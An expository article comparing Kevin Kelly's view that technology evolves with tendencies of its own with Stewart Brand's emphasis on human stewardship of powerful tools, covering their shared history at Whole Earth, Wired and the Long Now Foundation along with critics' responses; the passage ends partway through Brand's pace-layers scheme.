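# Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly on technology: self-directed evolution and human stewardship

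## How Brand and Kelly came to work together

Stewart Brand (born 1938) and Kevin Kelly (born 1952) are American writers and editors who have spent most of their careers on the relationship between people and technology. Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to useful books and equipment, in 1968. Kelly edited the magazine that grew out of it and later became the first executive editor of *Wired*, a magazine about digital culture. The two have worked together for four decades. Both are optimists and borrow much of their language from biology. Kelly argues in *Out of Control* (1994) and *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology evolves with tendencies of its own. Brand, from the Catalog's motto "We are as gods" to his book *Maintenance* (2026), is more concerned with people's responsibility to take care of powerful tools. They developed these views in the same magazines and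 institutions, often for the same readers.

### The Catalog and its successor

Brand trained as a biologist at Stanford University and served as an army officer before he turned to publishing. He started the Catalog as a twice-yearly periodical. In Whole Earth Review (1993), he wrote that it had delivered strictly "access to tools", by which he meant recommendations of the best do-it-yourself books, catalogs, magazines and gear. Readers learned what was worth getting, and where and how to get it. By the time of the Whole Earth Catalog (1970), an item had to be useful as a tool, relevant to independent education, high in quality or low in cost, and easy to obtain by mail. The staff kept revising the listings as users reported their experience.

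"Tool" therefore included books as well as saws. Brand explained why in the statement of purpose of the first Whole Earth Catalog (1968). He thought government, big business, formal education and the church exercised power from a distance, and he wanted to promote tools that helped individuals educate themselves and shape their own surroundings.

The phrase's origin is less settled. John Markoff, Brand's biographer, discussed it in an interview with the Long Now Foundation (2022). Brand credits the designer Buckminster Fuller, who held that the way to change the world is to give people a tool and teach them to use it. Markoff also credits Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, citing a 1967 journal Brand had forgotten and the talks Brand was then giving about Engelbart's computer system. If Markoff is right, computing was part of the idea from the start, and the usual picture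 of the Catalog as a manual for people going back to the land is incomplete. Markoff thinks the Catalog mainly affected city readers who were short of interesting information.

*The Last Whole Earth Catalog* won a National Book Award in 1972, and one of the judges quit in protest, complaining that it was not a book. Brand had already decided to close the catalog, a successful business, to see what would happen. He found nothing better to do, so in 1974 he restarted it as a magazine called *CoEvolution Quarterly*.

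The name came from biology. In coevolution, two or more living things, or people and their tools, keep adapting to each other. The butterfly specialist Paul Ehrlich, who had taught Brand at Stanford, and the botanist Peter Raven made the term famous with a 1964 paper, "Butterflies and Plants: A Study in Coevolution". Brand described its origin to Gillespie in 2026, in *Stewart Brand on Fixing Stuff, Modern Environmentalism, and the Nuclear Future*. Ehrlich had noticed that butterflies which looked identical fed on completely different plants in different regions. Over coffee, he and Raven complained that zoologists treated plants as "edible plastic", when plants were adapting to animals as much as animals were adapting to plants.

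Suppose a plant evolves a chemical that sickens caterpillars. The few caterpillars that tolerate it will leave more offspring, the plant's protection will weaken, and any plant with a new defence will then have the advantage. A biologist who follows only one of the two species will miss the cause of half the changes. Brand makes the strong claim that most evolution is coevolution, and he told Gillespie that this was why he named a magazine for it. Extending the word to people and tools is a looser analogy, since tools have no offspring and people copy and alter them.

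### From contributor to editor

According to the *Biography* on his website, Kelly left the University of Rhode Island after one year, spent most of the 1970s as a photographer in Asia, and then ran a mail-order business selling budget travel books. He first wrote for Brand's magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, as an outside contributor. Longform Podcast's *Episode 376* lists two of his pieces for the magazine, "Low-Rent Himalayas" (1981) and "Information as a Communicable Disease" (1984).

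By October 1984 he had joined the staff. That month *New Age Journal* published Kelly's *The Birth of a Network Nation*, a long report on online life in which he watches Brand at work in his office in Sausalito, California. Brand dials into the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), a network where people in distant places left messages for one another in running discussions. He looks in on a conference about the weather and laughs when he learns that a reported eruption in Indonesia was only a thunderstorm stuck over the volcano.

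Brand was then running the *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, which applied the formula of the *Whole Earth Catalog* to computer programs and failed as a business. In January 1985 its supplement, the *Whole Earth Software Review*, merged with *CoEvolution Quarterly* to become *Whole Earth Review*. Kelly edited the last issue of the old magazine and the first issue of the new one, and he remained editor until 1990. He also served as publisher and as director of the Point Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Whole Earth publications. Under him the magazine was early to report on virtual reality, artificial life and internet culture. In 1988 he edited *Signal*, a Whole Earth catalog of communication tools, which he regards as a precursor of *Wired*. Brand stepped down as editor in 1984 but kept writing, and he returned as guest editor for one issue in 1993. He remarked in that issue that anyone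 who had thought him crucial to the magazine had since learned otherwise from Kelly's years in charge.

### The Hackers Conference

In November 1984 Brand, his wife Ryan Phelan, and Kelly held a conference for three generations of programmers at a former army camp in the Marin Headlands, near San Francisco. Steven Levy's book *Hackers*, published that month, had given them the idea. The guests used "hacker" for an inventive programmer and resented its newer use for someone who breaks into computers. In the chronology attached to his *Biography*, Kelly says that he and Brand launched the conference and Phelan organized it. He dates it there to 1985, but he gives 1984 elsewhere on the same page, and Brand and Levy also give 1984.

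In *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*, Levy (2014) describes the session that made the event famous. He was moderating a discussion of the principle that information should be free. Andrew Fluegelman and Bob Wallace, two pioneers of freeware and shareware, had explained how they distributed their programs. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, objected that companies sometimes own a good program but neither sell it nor let anyone else have it. Brand, speaking for the first time, then said that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", and that the right information in the right place can change a life. But he added that "information wants to be free" too, because distributing it keeps getting cheaper, and that the two were "fighting against each other".

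"Wants" here is shorthand for economic pressure, and Brand meant the two pressures to be considered together. In *The history of “information wants to be free”*, Brand quotes his 1987 book *The Media Lab*, where he added that the tension would not go away because each round of new devices makes it worse. Many people repeated only half of the remark. In 1997, a writer in *Wired* called the belief that information wants to be free the "single dominant ethic" of the digital community.

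### The end of photographs as evidence

Brand and Kelly worked with Jay Kinney on the cover story of the July 1985 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, "Digital Retouching: The End of Photography as Evidence of Anything". Each of the three wrote passages under his own name. Large magazines had begun to lay out their pages on machines that scanned photographs with a laser and turned them into computer data. An operator could then "clone" one part of a picture over another by moving two linked cursors, set a short distance apart on the screen. The machine copied the color under the first cursor to the spot under the second. An operator could cover a hiker with a patch of sky this way, and the sky's grain would be copied too. *National Geographic* had already moved one of the pyramids of Giza in a photograph to fit its cover.

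To show how convincing the result could be, the authors faked their own cover. Two cartoonists built a flying saucer from thrift-shop plates and model kit parts, Brand photographed it, and technicians at a printing company spent six hours placing three saucers in a San Francisco street scene. The machine cost more than a million dollars, but the authors expected the practice to spread to nearly everyone, and Kinney pointed out that cheap digitizing equipment for home computers was already on sale.

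The article opens with an invented lawyer who asks a judge to exclude a photograph because it could be a fake and nobody can prove that it isn't. The lawyer adds that film, videotape and audiotape should be excluded too. Kelly argued that a century of reliable photographs had been an anomaly, and that readers would have to judge pictures as they had always judged print: "You can't trust the medium; you can only trust the source". He expected engineers to build machines that could detect alterations, but thought few people would own one. A few privileged publications would therefore advertise "organic", or unretouched, photographs, and their readers would have to take this on faith.

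Brand was more interested in what editors should promise. He bet that within a year public pressure would force *National Geographic* to declare that it would not electronically edit the content of its photographs. It would then have to enforce the rule rigorously or lose a century of trust. But he also saw that a magazine announcing "We don't cheat" would alert readers that it might. Kinney ended by saying that people might come to prize quality and originality, or they might tire of separating reality from image. In the second case, whoever had the most powerful transmitters and repeated themselves most would win.

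The authors proposed trustworthy sources, honest labels and rules that publishers kept, rather than a ban or a device. One article is too little evidence that Brand and Kelly's later disagreement had already begun, but their emphasis already differs. Kelly describes how trust will shift as the technique spreads, while Brand asks what the people in charge of it owe their readers.

The forecast about access held up well. Kelly (2008), in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, noted that any child could by then alter photographs better than the expensive machines of 1985 could, and he thought amateurs with ordinary software had begun to alter video too. His further claim that a still image is now no proof of anything goes too far, because courts still admit photographs, commonly when a witness vouches for them. This is close to what he had originally recommended.

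### The WELL, *Wired* and the Long Now Foundation

EIES, the network Kelly had watched Brand use, also led to the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a computer conferencing system for the San Francisco Bay Area and one of the first online communities. Brand, who co-founded it, dates it to 1984, while Kelly and the Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand* give 1985. Kelly helped launch it and sat on its board from the beginning until its sale to the online magazine Salon.

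Markoff, an early member of the WELL, told the Long Now Foundation that it never had more than fourteen thousand users and owed its outsized reputation to the free accounts Brand gave technology writers. Brand met the kind of hostility there that is now familiar from social media, quit the board and concluded that the WELL had failed as a social institution. Markoff says Brand kept his criticism private because he likes to be optimistic about technologies. His public verdicts on new technology may therefore be more optimistic than his private ones.

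*Wired* was much more Kelly's project than Brand's. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe conceived the magazine, and Kelly was its founding executive editor, starting before the first issue in January 1993 and staying until 1999. The shorter versions of his *Biography* call him a co-founder, while the longer one says, more precisely, that he helped launch the magazine. Brand belonged to the circle of writers who helped *Wired* get started, but on his website he doesn't list it among the ventures he founded or co-founded.

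The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, began with an email that the computer scientist Danny Hillis sent to friends in 1994 about building a mechanical clock that would run for millennia. Markoff says most of them thought the project was nuts, but Brand did not, and he proposed an equally long-lived library to go with it. *Wired* published Hillis's essay on the clock in 1995, while Kelly was executive editor. According to the foundation's *Timeline*, Brand incorporated a nonprofit called Clock/Library in 1996, the friends in the email conversation became its board, and it took its present name in 1997 at the suggestion of the musician Brian Eno.

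Accounts differ on whether this makes Kelly a co-founder. The Long Now Foundation names Brand, Hillis and Eno as its three founders. Kelly calls himself a "founding board member". In his chronology he calls himself a "charter" member and dates this to 1995, a year before the board existed. The record supports "founding board member". He later became co-chair and still sits on the board.

Brand and Kelly started the All Species Inventory with Phelan in 2000, an attempt to catalog every living species within one generation. It ran short of money, and in 2007 its organizers handed the mission to the Encyclopedia of Life. In 2001 Brand and Kelly set up Long Bets, where people stake money on predictions and answer for them in public. Brand founded the foundation's monthly talks in 2003 and chose the speakers for sixteen years, while Kelly co-hosted and wrote some of the summaries. Kelly also had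 the idea for Markoff's biography of Brand. When Markoff was preparing to leave *The New York Times* in 2016, Kelly told him he should write it.

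## Kelly's view: technology evolves with tendencies of its own

Kelly set out his view in two books. *Out of Control* (1994) is about machines, markets and computer programs that behave like living things, and how much control people must give up to get the best from them. *What Technology Wants* (2010) makes the much larger claim that technology as a whole evolves in directions nobody chose. The evidence for the earlier book's main idea is considerably better.

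### Growing machines instead of building them

Nobody can plan every event in a telephone network or an economy the way an engineer can plan every part of a clock. In his summary of *Out of Control*, Kelly concludes that as people make their machines and institutions more complex, they must also make them more biological to be able to manage them. He expected artificial evolution to become the most powerful force in technology.

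Kelly's model is the swarm system, which has many interacting parts and no central controller. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1995), in a review of *Out of Control*, retells one of his best examples. A crowd of 5,000 computer graphics experts steered a complicated flight simulator together, each voting from moment to moment on what to do. The crowd as a whole flew the plane although no single member did, which is an example of emergence.

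The Plexus Institute's notes on the book list the benefits and drawbacks Kelly sees in such systems. Swarms adapt to new conditions, evolve, survive damage and keep producing novelty. A hive that loses a hundred bees still works. But swarms are never optimal, because they duplicate effort, and they are slow to start, because they have to grow. Nobody can fully control, predict or understand them. Kelly's rule of thumb is to use "clockware" where a job demands supreme control and "swarmware" where it demands supreme adaptability. The rule is more cautious than the book's title, but it gives little help with a job that demands both, such as running an electricity grid.

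Kelly explains feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as input, with a riddle that Brand put to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson in the early 1970s. What color does a chameleon turn on a mirror? The animal tries to match its background, which is its own reflection. Bateson expected it to settle in the middle of its color range. Brand thought it would cycle through its colors forever. Gerald Hall, another of Bateson's students, said it would keep the color it arrived with, which Kelly finds the most logical answer.

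A small calculation shows how each of them could be right. Suppose the animal changes its color by k times the difference between its own color and the color it sees. In a perfect mirror the difference is always zero, so nothing changes, as Hall said. But if the animal reacts to the color it saw a moment ago, any change causes another in the opposite direction, k times as large. If k is less than 1, the changes die away. If k is exactly 1, the animal alternates between two colors forever, and if k is larger, the changes grow until they reach the limits of its color range, which is close to Brand's answer. Bateson's answer needs a further assumption, such as a natural pull toward the middle of the range.

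Kelly likewise writes that the outcome depends on delays and sensitivities, which engineers adjust to make a system hold steady or keep changing. He also tried the experiment with a mirrored box and an anole, a cheaper color-changing lizard. The anole kept returning to one shade of green, with spells of brown. He put little trust in this result because anoles turn the same green when frightened, and because looking into the box added his own face to the lizard's surroundings.

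### Hillis's sorting networks

An experiment by Danny Hillis, who later proposed the Long Now Foundation's clock, gives Kelly's argument some of its best support. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes a search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, called exchanges, each of which compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The network must sort every possible input, and the goal is to use as few exchanges as possible. For 16 items, Bose and Nelson needed 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

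Hillis bred his networks on a parallel computer. He began with 65,536 networks arranged on a grid, each with 60 to 120 exchanges. In every generation the computer tested the networks on sample inputs, discarded the worse half and combined neighboring survivors into offspring, with occasional random mutations. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 design. Hillis found two reasons: the population got stuck on decent designs that could improve only by first getting worse, and most tests had become so easy that nearly every network passed.

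He then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, and its score was how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed the flaw spread too, and the design lost its advantage. These runs showed no tendency to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 exchanges.

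That is four fewer than without parasites, but one more than Green's. Hillis had also given the search a head start by starting every network with a pattern of 32 exchanges that most of the best known designs shared. He chose the goal, the scoring and the breeding rules too, and left only the remaining exchanges to evolution. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of Kelly's thesis, that people can get good results by controlling the conditions and leaving details to a process like evolution. It is much weaker evidence about a system for which nobody has set a goal, such as an economy.

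Mitchell, who directed research on adaptive computation at the Santa Fe Institute, expected such methods to matter but called them "promising but not proven". She worried that an almost religious faith in evolution would lead to the kind of disappointment that followed early promises about AI. She also objected that Kelly attributes a special logic and kind of causality to swarms, when the scientist's job is to find the mechanism. Hillis's experiment supports her objection, because he could explain in ordinary terms why the parasites helped, even though the results were hard to predict.

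### The technium and its tendencies

By 2010 Kelly had extended his argument from particular swarm systems to all of technology. On the day *What Technology Wants* came out, he explained it in a talk of the same name, hosted by Joanne Myers (2010). He held up his cellphone, which was about the size of a stone tool. A caveman could make the stone tool alone, but a phone requires roughly a thousand other technologies, which depend on one another. Kelly calls this interconnected system the technium, and he includes art, institutions and ideas in it.

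The dependence is real, but Kelly's use of "technology" covers too much. Evgeny Morozov (2011), in *A Severe Maverick Complex*, points out that Kelly counts both a military laser and Gandhi's civil disobedience as technological. Morozov complains that this lets Kelly credit technology with the benefits of law and education, then return to the word's ordinary meaning when he recommends more gadgets. A poor country choosing between cheap laptops and teachers needs to distinguish the two meanings.

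Kelly says the technium "wants" things in the way a plant wants light, which it leans toward without knowing it. As in Brand's remark about information, "wants" is shorthand for a pressure. Kelly thinks the technium drifts toward greater complexity, diversity, specialization and energy efficiency, among other things.

He also thinks these tendencies continue those of life. The first organisms had one type of cell and the human body has about 250, just as the first general-purpose hammer led to many specialized ones. He extends the series back to the stars, saying that more energy passes each second through a gram of sunflower than through a gram of the sun, and still more through a gram of computer chip. But this ranking does not show that a single cause produced everything in it.

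The biologist Jerry Coyne attacked Kelly's comparison of technology with life in his *New York Times* review (2010). He argued that because the first organism was simple, any change had to make life more complex, so average complexity can rise without any push toward it. A large proportion of life is still microbial, and fleas and tapeworms have become simpler. Coyne also cited the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that humans owe their existence to the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs, though he acknowledged that biologists still disagree about how repeatable evolution is.

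Kelly had heard the objection before the book appeared. At the New York Public Library, the journalist Robert Krulwich told him that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution. "Well, they're wrong!" Kelly answered, according to *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. That reply doesn't answer Coyne's argument about averages, and Coyne has the stronger case. But his argument weakens Kelly's claims about biology more than his account of technology. Inventors deliberately copy what works and try to improve it, so technology could have a direction even if evolution had none.

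### Simultaneous invention

Kelly's main evidence for such a direction is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Kelly (2009) collected dozens of cases in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on February 14, 1876. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46 percent believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 percent said three or more times.

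The psychologist Dean Simonton sorted 1,546 discoveries that had been made independently by more than one person, according to how many people had made each. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many independent attempts each have a small chance of success. Kelly infers that individual discoverers are largely replaceable, because if one fails, another will succeed.

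Kelly gives the example of the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries derived it in secrecy, but they used different notation and assumptions, and only two teams built it into their experiments. One of those two made the atomic bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable in the abstract, but its form was not, and the form can matter more. Similarly, he thinks someone was bound to invent the electric light bulb, but not necessarily one with a filament of carbonized bamboo.

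These cases show that a discovery is often within reach of several people at once, but they show less about how technology develops over the long run. The nuclear teams started from the same physics, because scientists had published the discovery of fission in 1939. As Coyne says, inventions build on earlier inventions, and the brains that produce them are alike. He adds that some things were invented only once, such as the wheel, which he says reached the Americas from Eurasia. That example is weaker than he thought, because potters in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, although people there apparently never used wheels for transport.

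Jason Collins, in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, raises the subtler problem that inventors arriving at the same invention does not prove it was the only one they could have reached. All possible inventions can be pictured as a landscape in which height stands for usefulness. If the landscape has one peak, every climber will end up there, but if it has many, climbers who start in the same valley may still meet on the nearest peak without seeing the others.

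Some of Kelly's evidence also calls for caution. He quotes Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes, in which both parties could prove they had working models within a year of each other in 70 percent of cases. But Jaffe's sample consisted of disputes over near-simultaneous inventions, so the cases were already close in time. Kelly also suggests that Lamarck might have discovered natural selection if Darwin and Wallace had died young, but Lamarck died in 1829, years before Darwin had the idea.

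Coyne's most serious objection is that if only the "conceptual essence" of an invention is inevitable, and everything looks inevitable in hindsight, no evidence could count against Kelly's theory. Kelly admits that indisputable proof would require running history again. One can still defend the narrower claim that once the supporting technologies exist and many people are looking, somebody usually finds some version of the next step before long.

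### What people can still choose

Kelly does not think that inevitability leaves people helpless. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, some tinkerer will eventually build a prototype of almost anything that can exist. In the stronger sense, a technology becomes dominant regardless of what people decide. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and later put commercial versions in phone booths, but it never had more than about 500 subscribers and canceled the service. Writing 45 years after the fair, Kelly noted that video calls worked well but were still uncommon. They have since become ordinary, which supports his suggestion that the Picturephone came too early. The example also shows that his theory is hard to test, because he can count a success as inevitable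 and a failure as merely early.

Kelly describes technology as the product of three forces. Physics and self-organization set the broad sequence, past decisions narrow the options, and people choose among those that remain. He compares this to growing up, where every child becomes a teenager, but genes, upbringing and the child's own decisions determine what kind of adult they become. He thinks electrification was inevitable, but that societies could choose between alternating and direct current, or between profit-making and nonprofit suppliers, and that such choices later affected the internet.

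Kelly uses the Amish as his example of people who choose deliberately which technologies to use. Many Amish communities, for instance, keep telephones out of the home but allow a shared one in a booth outside. Joseph Reagle (2010), in a review also titled *What Technology Wants*, explains that the lesson Kelly takes from them is to watch what a technology does to other people and perhaps delay adopting it to be better prepared. Kelly thinks humanity as a whole cannot wait fifty or a hundred years in this way, since there would be nobody else to watch. He therefore prefers the proactionary principle, under which people try a technology at once and correct it as they go.

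In his talk Kelly praised Amish life as secure and supportive. Neighbors rebuild a house that burns down and pay one another's medical bills. The drawback is that a girl will become a housewife, and a boy may farm or learn a trade but will never be a mathematician. Few outsiders choose this life, which Kelly takes as evidence in favor of technology. But he also says that most Amish young people return to the community after a period of freedom, which by the same reasoning is evidence in favor of Amish life.

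Kelly usually writes about what "we" choose, and Morozov replies that this hides who has power. Facebook may redefine privacy simply to make a profit, and nobody need treat the result as inevitable. It is also not enough to say that technology increases options, since mobile payments gave corrupt policemen in Kenya a new way to take bribes that investigators found harder to detect. Morozov also cites the QWERTY keyboard, which he says won because it came early and had influential backers, but that example fits Kelly's second force, the weight of past decisions. The objection about power is much harder for Kelly to reconcile with his view. Even a friendly review, Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), found that he underestimated monopolies and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

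Fred Turner's history of the Whole Earth network, *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), helps explain the omission. Turner describes how part of the 1960s counterculture moved from political struggle to tools, shared consciousness and small communities. He traces this outlook from the *Whole Earth Catalog* through the WELL to *Wired*, where it combined with enthusiasm for deregulated markets. His book appeared four years before *What Technology Wants*, so it covers the tradition Kelly came from but doesn't assess that book. Kelly answers this kind of worry with his third force, collective choice, but he says little about how people with unequal power make such choices.

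Reagle's main complaint is that Kelly ignores decades of scholarship on whether technology determines history. Kelly recommends a good collection on the question, *Does Technology Drive History?*, but doesn't engage with its arguments. Morozov adds that the French thinker Jacques Ellul had already used simultaneous invention to argue that technology is autonomous, a prospect Ellul found alarming. Kelly does quote Ellul and the political theorist Langdon Winner, so the charge that he ignores the earlier debate is a little too strong. But much of what he adds is optimism and arguments from biology, and the biological arguments are the weakest part of his case.

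### Slightly more good than harm

Kelly's optimism is more restrained than his reputation suggests. In the same talk he granted that about half of what technology produces is "crap". He argued that every new technology can do harm or good, but that it also gives people a choice they did not have before, which tips the balance toward good. If people create even a tenth of a percent more than they destroy each year, he argued, the surplus will compound over centuries into a civilization. He later used the term "protopia", in contrast to utopia, for a future that gets slightly better each year and is full of new problems.

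Kelly's arithmetic is correct, but at a tenth of a percent a year, anything takes nearly 700 years to double. In the same answer he also spoke of "a half plus 10 percent", so the numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Kelly also assumes that an extra option is always worth something. But a new weapon gives its owner an option while endangering everyone else, and a single great catastrophe could wipe out centuries of small gains.

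Kelly says that people have a moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world. He argues that we would have lost Mozart's music if Mozart had been born before the piano, and that somewhere a child is growing up whose instrument nobody has invented yet. He also wants people to find the right use for each technology. He says that spraying DDT around houses to fight malaria is a better use than spraying it over millions of acres of cotton, which was a terrible one. This is sensible advice, but it means that the good a technology does depends on the people who choose how to use it.

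### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

In 1995 Kelly bet on his optimism during a *Wired* interview with Kirkpatrick Sale, an author known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Sale predicted that industrial civilization would collapse within a few decades, and Kelly pressed him for a date and offered to bet. According to the exchange reproduced in Elon University's database of predictions, Kelly wagered $1,000, which he called "easy money", that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to suffering three disasters at once: the collapse of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental catastrophes.

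William Patrick, who had edited books by both Kelly and Sale, decided their bet on the last day of 2020, and Kelly (2021) published the decision in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick gave the environmental count to Sale because fires, floods, melting ice and record heat had brought the world at least close to disaster. He gave the economic count clearly to Kelly because unemployment was no crisis even in a pandemic, leading currencies were stable and the Dow had reached 30,000. On war between rich and poor, he weighed the growth of Asia's middle class against terrorism, riots and political unrest, and called it a toss-up with an edge to Sale. But the bet's wording required all three disasters to converge, so Kelly won, in what Patrick called "a squeaker".

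Kelly accepted that Sale's environmental prediction was half true and regretted using the word "close", which he thought arbitrary. He argued that Sale had judged the problems fairly well but underestimated people's ability to deal with them. He offered a second bet, $2,000 on the next 25 years, which Sale declined. A year later, according to Dave Karpf's *the two bets* (2023), Sale conceded the first bet and agreed to send a check to the Long Now Foundation.

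Karpf thinks Patrick read the terms of the bet uncharitably to Sale. If the question is instead whether the world had moved toward Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism since 1995, Karpf believes Kelly did badly. Patrick's reading follows the words of the bet more closely, but those words made Kelly's side easy because Sale needed all three disasters to happen. If each had an independent even chance, all three would happen only one time in eight. Sale's odds would be better if the disasters tended to occur together, as he expected. Even so, a prediction of total collapse can fail while much of the pessimism behind it is justified.

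A better-known bet shows how much luck can matter. In 1980 Paul Ehrlich, Brand's former teacher, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. Simon won. Karpf reports that economists later tested every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 63 percent of the time. The Sale bet is also a single result. It counts against Sale's timetable, but it can't show that technology does more good than harm.

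Kelly has also changed his mind about how complex technology will become. In 2010 he considered three futures and bet on the one in which most technology stays simple because simple things work. He thought it only remotely possible that the most complex things people use in a day would be beyond any one person's comprehension. In *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, Cooperman (2023) asked whether he still held to his bet. Kelly replied that "we are moving towards #3", the future he had thought least likely. He had already written in *Out of Control* that people give up intelligibility, among other things, when they use swarm systems. If he is now right that everyday technology will also become unintelligible, people will find it harder to make the informed choices on which his optimism depends.

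## Brand's view: powerful tools require stewardship

Brand opened the first *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 with the line "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." He was inviting readers to learn to make good use of some of the remarkable powers people already had. Four decades later, in *We Are As Gods and Have to Get Good at It*, Brand (2009) changed "might as well" to "have to", citing climate change. He expected the planet and life to survive it, but thought it could be disastrous for civilization.

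The new wording turns a choice into a duty. People are already changing the climate by accident, so leaving the planet alone is no longer an option. Brand said that beavers and earthworms also reshape their surroundings, and that people would now have to do so on the scale of the whole planet. While Kelly looks for the direction in which technology tends to go, Brand asks people for stewardship, or lasting responsibility for the condition of something. His confidence that they can manage it worries his friend Brian Eno. In Film Platform's *We Are As Gods* (2022), the transcript of a documentary about Brand, Eno calls him "an evangelical optimist which may be quite dangerous".

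### The case in *Whole Earth Discipline*

In *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009), Brand defends dense cities, genetically modified crops, geoengineering research, and nuclear power, all of which many environmentalists disliked. He summarized the case in a talk that year.

Cities then held over half the world's people on about 2.8 percent of its ice-free land. Brand expected that share of land to reach only about 3 percent when 70 or 80 percent of people lived in cities. Villagers who move to town stop cutting firewood and hunting wild animals, so forests and wildlife recover. City dwellers also need less energy for heating and travel. These are real advantages, but a city covers much less land than it takes to feed it, and people who grow richer there consume more.

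Brand argues that modified crops need less farmland because they yield more, and that plants containing their own pesticide need less spraying. He also praised crops that tolerate weedkiller, because farmers can wait until the weeds come up and then kill them all. He didn't mention that weeds had already begun to evolve resistance, which is surprising because he had named a magazine after coevolution. He blamed environmentalists for starvation in Africa, saying that European hostility had kept most governments there from accepting the crops. That charge needs evidence about particular countries and harvests, which he didn't give in the talk.

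Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth. Brand wanted engineers to test whether people could do the same, perhaps over the Arctic alone. Thawing permafrost there could release large amounts of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and only five or six nations are directly involved. But cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift tropical rains, so farmers in West Africa would also have a stake in the experiment. Brand admitted that planetary problems require forms of governance that don't exist yet. He hoped the largest governments would collaborate, and feared that a climate catastrophe might otherwise produce "a bad planetary government".

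### The dispute over nuclear power

Brand had opposed nuclear power because of its waste, but he changed his mind when he concluded that the practical alternative was burning coal. Wind and solar power seemed inadequate to him, partly because they take up a lot of land. He said that about 80 solar projects proposed for Southern California would use 1,000 square miles of living desert. Wind and solar also stop when the wind drops or the sun sets, so without storage they can't supply "baseload", the power that is always on.

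Amory Lovins, chief scientist of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, attacked the book's nuclear chapter that October. In *Four Nuclear Myths*, Lovins (2009) argued that Brand had compared nuclear power with the wrong competitors. Nuclear power looks good against coal alone, but Lovins calculated that each dollar spent on new reactors would save 2 to 20 times less carbon than a dollar spent on efficiency, small renewable sources, or plants that produce both heat and electricity. Because reactors take so long to build, they would also save 20 to 40 times less carbon per year. Brand had dismissed efficiency because it could not replace every coal plant. Lovins replied that no single source could, as Brand himself agreed.

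On baseload, Lovins pointed out that a grid has to be reliable as a whole, even though every plant on it sometimes fails. From 2003 to 2007, American coal plants were out of service 12.3 percent of the time, gas plants 11.8 percent and nuclear plants 10.6 percent. Utilities cope by having plants back one another up, and he thought they could do the same with wind farms in different places. He cited a Stanford study in which connecting at least ten wind farms made a third of their average output as dependable as baseload power. This contradicts the claim that wind can supply no steady power, but the other two-thirds still needs storage, backup or flexible customers.

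Lovins complained that he had given Brand five papers over the years and that Brand would not discuss their substance. In his talk two months earlier, Brand had said that wind farms have the same cost problem as reactors, since both are expensive upfront and may go through three investors before anyone makes money. That point about financing doesn't address Lovins's comparison of carbon saved per dollar. In 2026 Brand told Gillespie that the opposition to nuclear power "got outlived", because younger people did not inherit the fear and some of the wealthy ones want the electricity for computing. He also said that solar power had gone much farther than he ever expected, and he now expects both nuclear and solar to grow.

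Lovins's argument about cost and speed has proved stronger than Brand's. Solar power became far cheaper after 2009, while the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Brand's worry about steady power has held up better. Batteries have reduced the problem, but a grid that depends mostly on sun and wind still needs power during long dark, calm spells. Lovins's carbon figures are for new reactors, so they don't settle whether to keep an old one running.

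### Pace layers

Brand already had a theory of how civilizations absorb change, which he drew from architecture and published in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). The English architect Frank Duffy had observed that the layers of an office building wear out at different rates. The shell lasts perhaps 50 years, the wiring and plumbing about 15, and the interior walls five to seven, while the furniture may move every month. Brand expanded this scheme in *How Buildings Learn* (1994), and in 1996 he and Eno drew a version for a whole civilization.

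In *Pace Layers*, a Long Now Foundation essay adapted from the 1999 book, Brand lists six layers from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Fashion tries things out irresponsibly, and commerce takes up some of them. Infrastructure, which includes sewers, schools and science, pays back too slowly for ordinary investors. Governance should change more slowly still. Culture moves at the pace of language and religion. European names for the months have varied greatly since 1500, but the signs of the zodiac have kept their names for millennia.

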